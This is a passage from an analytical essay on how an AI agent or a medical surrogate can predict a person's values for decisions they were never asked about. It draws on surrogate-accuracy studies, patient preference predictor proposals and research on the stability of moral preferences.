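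Even then, we couldn't conclude that no link exists, because a weak link may not improve accuracy at all. Suppose 66% of people support universal healthcare, 66% support cameras, and the two views correlate at 0.3. About 72% of those who support universal healthcare also support cameras, compared with about 54% of those who oppose it. The best guess is "supports cameras" in both cases, so knowing someone's view of healthcare wouldn't make the guesses more accurate, although it changes the odds considerably.

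A better test would therefore have the model state a probability for each answer and score those probabilities, as Park and colleagues did for 200 of their participants. It would also tell the model how common each answer is, so that the model couldn't fail just by misjudging the average. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) does this, and has the model use a person's answers on some subjects to predict their answers on others. But its questions are political and include which party is most competent, so party loyalty could connect the answers. To find out whether moral views carry over, researchers would need questions like Ruth's, on which the parties have no position.

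## Extrapolating a person's values to decisions an AI has not asked about

Suppose Ruth has an AI agent that answers routine emails, does her shopping and manages her savings. From her past instructions, the agent has some idea of how she treats colleagues and which charities she supports. She also owns a few shares in the company with the polluting factory. While she is on a long flight, the shareholders vote on whether to close the factory, and the agent has to vote for her or abstain. A hospital faces a similar problem when an unconscious patient has left no instructions about a treatment.

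### A simple model

We can write a person's view in any domain as a sum of four parts:

view = domain average + general tendency + domain-specific part + noise

The domain average is what people in general think. The general tendency is how much stricter or more lenient than average this person is across all domains. The domain-specific part is their lasting view of this domain, and noise is whatever would change if we asked again.

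Suppose that views have the same spread in every domain and that any two domains correlate at ρ (the Greek letter rho). If we know how far a person is from the average in k domains, the best prediction for a new domain is its own average plus a fraction of the person's mean difference from the average in the others. That fraction, or weight, is

weight = kρ / (1 + (k - 1)ρ)

The share of variance that the prediction explains is ρ times the weight. The table shows the results if ρ is 0.3.

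| Known domains | Weight | Variance explained | Chance of being on the same side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 9% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 14% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 20% | 65% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 24% | 66% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 30% | 68% |

Data from more domains gives a better estimate of a person's general tendency, but that tendency accounts for only 30% of the variation in the new domain. The other 70% is domain-specific or noise, which information about other domains cannot predict.

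If Ruth is one standard deviation more lenient than average in one known domain, we should expect her to be 0.30 standard deviations more lenient in the new one. If her leniency averages one standard deviation above the norm across five known domains, we should expect her to be 0.68 standard deviations more lenient in the new one. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because it combines what we know about Ruth with what we know about people in general.

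An agent that skipped this step and assumed that Ruth differs from the average by the same amount in every domain could do worse than one that always guessed the average. With one known domain, its average squared error would be 1.40, compared with 1.00 for guessing the average and 0.91 for partial pooling. With five known domains, the errors would be 0.84, 1.00 and 0.80, so the assumption would do much less harm.

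The domain average often matters more than what we know about the person. Suppose 80% of people would vote to close the factory. If Ruth is one standard deviation more lenient than average in one other domain, there is still a 71% chance that she would vote to close it. If she is that lenient on average over five domains, the chance is 57%. The agent's best guess in both cases is that she would vote to close it, but it should be much less sure in the second.

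### Where the model misleads

Some domains are much more closely related than others. A single domain that correlates at 0.6 with the new one explains 36% of the variance, more than an unlimited number of domains that correlate at 0.3. What Ruth once said about a farm that polluted a lake may therefore be more useful to the agent than everything it knows about her charities and colleagues. But someone has to work out which domains are related, and theories of moral judgment differ on this.

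Protected values cause a different problem, because the model treats views as points on a continuous scale. If the factory's waste would wipe out a species of fish, perhaps 30% of people like Ruth would refuse to allow it however many jobs it saved, and the rest would allow it to save a hundred jobs. Averaging these two positions gives a view that none of them holds, so the agent would do better to consider both possibilities and find out which is true of Ruth.

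The model also needs an estimate of the average answer in the new domain, and averages can differ a lot even between similar questions. For example, only a minority of Baron and Leshner's students ruled out eating tuna caught in a way that killed many dolphins, but nearly all ruled out dumping trash in a river. Someone who used the tuna result to predict answers about the river would have been wrong about most of the students. For a decision that nobody has surveyed, uncertainty about the average could easily outweigh the benefit of knowing the person.

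### How well families predict

Doctors have faced this problem for much longer than AI developers. When patients can't decide and have left no clear advance directive, most US states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. To test how well surrogates do this, researchers ask people what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and have their surrogates guess the answers.

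*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the combined result of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right in about 68% of cases. Those the patients had picked were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a rule based on what most Americans want, which uses no information about the individual patient. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that they otherwise don't. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates, despite years of living with the patient, were right 78.4% of the time.

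The comparison is imperfect because these scenarios were probably easier than the others, and some described the patient's chances so vaguely that the researchers had to decide whether the rule should count them as good or bad. The rule and the surrogates may also have been wrong about different people. A daughter might know that her father is an exception to the rule but misjudge him on a question where he agrees with most people. If so, combining the rule with surrogates' judgments could be more accurate than using either alone.

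Agreement can also be high almost entirely because most people give the same answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who considered treatments for a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so guessing "yes" for everybody would have been right slightly more often. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement. Across the study's four scenarios, it ranged from -0.02 to 0.18.

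It is less clear whether discussing treatment with the patient makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates who had done so were no more accurate. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussions were associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and another small study in which surrogates did better after hearing the patient talk about values. Perhaps a conversation helps only when it covers something close to the decision the surrogate later has to make.

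### Predicting from a person's own records

If the average preference predicts a patient's wishes as well as a relative does, a computer could make the prediction. Ethicists have proposed a tool for this, called a patient preference predictor, which would use a large survey to estimate what people of the patient's age, sex and background want. Critics object that this fails to respect patients, because their treatment would depend on what similar people think rather than on their own values.

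Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, try to answer this objection with a version they call the P4. They would further train a language model on text by or about the patient, such as medical records, questionnaires, emails and perhaps social media posts. Developers could train it on the medical material more often to give that material more weight. The P4 would then predict which treatment the patient would want, how certain the patient would be, and how much they would want their family to be involved.

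The P4 proposal relies on preferences carrying over between domains. Earp and colleagues note that language models can already predict people's film ratings and survey answers, and they expect medical preferences to be predictable too, though they admit that this is "no small leap". But a model that predicts film ratings has usually seen the person's other film ratings. Its success shows that the method can work within a domain, which isn't enough for a P4 that has to predict a person's view about feeding tubes from emails about other things.

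*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tests a simpler predictor on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The predictor estimated whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped, and was right up to 70.6% of the time. One version used only demographics, another used data that hospitals are likely to have, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners. Since demographics alone were enough to outperform partners, this comparison shows little about how much personal information helps.

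In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that if the patient's records contain statements that bear on the decision, doctors and relatives should read those statements, with their dates and context, and that if the records contain nothing relevant, the P4's predictions sound like the patient but are based on patterns in the general population. Marchegiani would rather have an AI system search the records and quote what the patient said for and against each treatment.

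This seems right for clear statements. If Ruth wrote last year that she never wants a feeding tube, nobody needs a model to predict her preference. But much of the evidence will probably be weaker. She may have written that she dreads depending on others, but also chosen a risky operation for the chance of a longer life. A search would find both, and her family would then have to decide how much each one matters, which they may not be good at, judging by their record.

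Marchegiani's worry about misleading predictions is harder to answer. Nobody can tell from a P4's answer how much of it comes from the patient. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that language models can sound confident whatever the evidence, and suggest that a P4 should calculate and state its uncertainty. An explicit model with partial pooling could also report, for example, that 70% of similar patients would refuse the treatment and that Ruth's own statements raise the estimate to 78%. Her family would then know that most of the prediction comes from other people.

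In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to their critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody can fully check such predictions, since the patient can't say whether they are right. Even if patients recover, what happened to them may have changed their minds. Researchers can only test a predictor by giving imagined scenarios to people who can still answer, and those answers change too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review that found that about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to predict.

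### Asking in the new domain

When the person can answer, asking them about the decision is usually better than predicting their answer from other domains. People's first answers to sacrificial dilemmas explained about 44% of the variance in their answers a week later, while in the model above, unlimited information about other domains explains only 30%.

If the agent expects many decisions of the same kind, asking the person a few questions could help with all of them. In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, predicted people's choices between treatments from some of their other choices. It was right 53% of the time after seeing five answers and 64% after ten, and further answers made little difference. So one or two questions may not be enough when each choice involves several trade-offs, but a hundred may waste the person's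 time.

Predictions can also make it easier to ask people what they want. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion by two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style, that a P4 could draft a person's advance directive while the person can still correct it. Mistakes would then do much less harm, because the person would see them before anyone acted on them. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version now in development that asks people about structured scenarios to learn how they weigh a long life against comfort, independence and the burden on others.

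A person may still answer the same question differently on different days. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the sixty cases appeared in every session. In the larger of their two studies, which analysed 52 people, answers to the three easy cases among these six were over 99% stable. For the other three, on which people disagreed, 12% to 14% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six cases.

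Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session and compared what the models would choose for every possible pair of patients.

| Models compared, larger study | Same choice |
|---|---|
| Different people | 73% |
| Different sessions of the same person | 80% |
| Different sessions of an invented person who always follows one fixed rule | 89% |

The invented person scores below 100% because sixty choices aren't enough to identify a rule exactly. Real people scored well below the invented person, so they probably weighed the patients' features somewhat differently from day to day. One session of a person's choices predicted that person only about 6 points better than a stranger's choices did. This gap probably understates how distinctive people are, because the models of different people used all of their sessions, which made them less noisy.

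Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, and they changed their answers more often when the two patients were nearly equal by their own priorities. This makes it hard to learn a person's values from a few questions, because close cases reveal the most about how someone weighs one feature against another but also get the least stable answers. An agent that asks Ruth one hard question and applies her answer to many other decisions could be relying on a passing mood.

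Asking people for their reasons didn't help predict their choices in a project on heart transplants. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) compared a simple formula, which gives each consideration a fixed weight, with language models that could also read participants' explanations, and none of the language models predicted choices better than the formula. The formula was, however, more accurate for people who had given explanations than for participants in general, perhaps because those people chose more carefully.

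An AI system can also influence a person's answer by asking the question. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants discussed how they had reacted when an AI model or a group of people disagreed with their moral judgments. One had considered an act "categorically wrong" until the AI described the situation as ambiguous and said that saving five people might be right. Participants didn't treat the AI as the final authority, but if an agent argues with Ruth before recording her view, the record may partly reflect the agent's view.

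### When to leave the decision to someone else

An agent can't ask about everything, so it has to weigh the harm a mistake would do against the inconvenience of an interruption. If it is 65% sure which of two gifts Ruth would prefer, and the wrong one would cost £10 to return, the expected loss from guessing is £3.50. Ruth might well prefer that to a phone call during a meeting. If the wrong choice would cost £10,000, the expected loss is £3,500 and the agent should call her.

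In the factory vote, abstaining is a reasonable way to wait, since a few shares will almost never decide the result. Doctors rarely have a neutral option. If they keep a patient on a feeding tube until somebody is sure what the patient wanted, the patient gets a treatment he or she may have wanted to refuse.

The agent may also misclassify a high-stakes decision as a minor one. If it has no record of Ruth's view that nobody may cause an extinction, it could treat a vote about a factory as a minor financial matter. A fixed list of decisions that always need her approval, such as those about health, legal rights or anything irreversible, would catch some of these cases but miss the ones that are serious only to her.

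Leaving a medical decision to relatives is hard to justify by accuracy alone, but people may also care who decides. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported using predictors of the patient's preferences, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how the decision is made. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they had tried to do what was best for the patient, whatever the patient would have chosen.

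Patients may care less about their relatives' role in decisions. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. An agent or a hospital could ask people in advance whom they would trust with a decision. The answer to that one question would be useful in many domains where the person's own views are unknown.

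### Following the norms of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think developers rely too much on people's preferences. They accept that a model of someone's preferences can work well in a narrow setting, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to weigh quality against price. But they expect such a model to generalise poorly, because it is based on judgments about one kind of task. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards that fit its role, negotiated by the people it affects. For a general assistant, those standards include avoiding "unwarranted extrapolation of preferences from one context to another".

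Sometimes a norm like this makes prediction unnecessary. Suppose Ruth's agent finds a colleague's false expense claim while sorting her email. It could follow the ordinary standard for a human assistant, which is to tell her what it found and let her decide whether to report it. Then it wouldn't need to predict her decision from her views on kidneys.

But norms often leave the choice to the individual. In many countries, the norm for treating unconscious patients is to do what they would have wanted, which still has to be predicted. Ruth's vote raises the same problem, because a good assistant should vote as the shareholder would wish. Partial pooling doesn't necessarily conflict with the advice of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. It extrapolates only as far as the known correlation allows, and if that correlation is zero, it ignores the person's answers from other domains. Their advice matters most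 when nobody knows the correlation, since any weight given to those answers would then be a guess.

Someone also has to decide which community's norms apply. If most people in Ruth's town depend on the factory, the local norm may be to protect jobs, while her friends elsewhere may expect her to protect the river. If a norm is just the majority's view, following it would override Ruth whenever she disagrees. Norms also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that developers usually train AI models on a snapshot of people's preferences, which doesn't update as people and the world change. An agent that learned the norms of five years ago could be as out of date as one that learned Ruth's old opinions.

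### What the person would think after reflection

All of these responses take people's views more or less as they are. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a more ambitious target in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI system acting for humanity as a whole should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. An agent could apply the same idea to Ruth alone by asking what she would want if she had thought carefully about the factory.

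The idea works best for mistakes about facts. If Ruth wants to keep the factory open because she believes the river will recover in a month, and scientists expect it to take fifty years, her agent has good reason to think she would change her mind. The agent could also tell her the scientists' estimate and see whether she does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this kind of correction as a partial solution, because people can also change their values without learning new facts.

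Conflicts between values are much harder. If Ruth used reflective equilibrium, what she gave up might depend on which argument she heard first. If two equally careful ways of reflecting would lead her to opposite votes, there may be no single answer for the agent to find. Deciding which kind of reflection counts also requires values. Some people trust a calm calculation of costs and benefits, while others would want to spend a week with the families who live by the river.

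Researchers could test a modest version by predicting what people will think after hearing both sides and considering them for a week. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that such predictions would probably be less accurate than predictions of current views. An agent that acts on Ruth's imagined future opinion, against her current one, would therefore be relying on the less accurate prediction. It would be safer to give her the argument and let her reflect on it herself.

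### When a machine makes the choice

Some decisions are new because an AI system makes them. Ruth's agent might negotiate with a neighbour's agent that runs on a much weaker model, and could get a better price by exploiting the weaker agent's mistakes. Ruth has probably never thought about whether this is fair, and there may be no survey of what most people think.

People can judge a familiar choice differently when a machine makes it. In experiments published in 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues described a dilemma in which either a human or a robot had to decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. People expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more if it didn't make it. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2018 that people are averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, though less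 so when the machine only gives advice. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) cites that work and a study that found discrimination by an algorithm causes less moral outrage than discrimination by a person.

These differences aren't all in the same direction. People seem to be less outraged when machines discriminate, to want machines to save the greater number of people, and to prefer that machines not decide at all. An agent therefore can't estimate the average view of its own choice by adjusting the average view of a human's choice by a fixed amount.

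But these are differences between averages, and the people who most readily accept a sacrifice by a human may also most readily accept one by a robot. If so, Ruth's views on human decisions would still help predict her views on machine decisions, once we knew the average for machine decisions. Researchers could test this by having the same people judge several choices, each made once by a human and once by a machine, with a few weeks in between. If machine decisions form a domain of their own, people's judgments of two different machine choices should correlate more strongly than their judgments of the same choice made by a human and by a machine.

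Ruth may also want her agent to act differently than she would. She might vote to keep the factory open if she were at the meeting, but object to software casting that vote for her. Even a perfect prediction of her vote wouldn't show whether she wants the agent to cast it.
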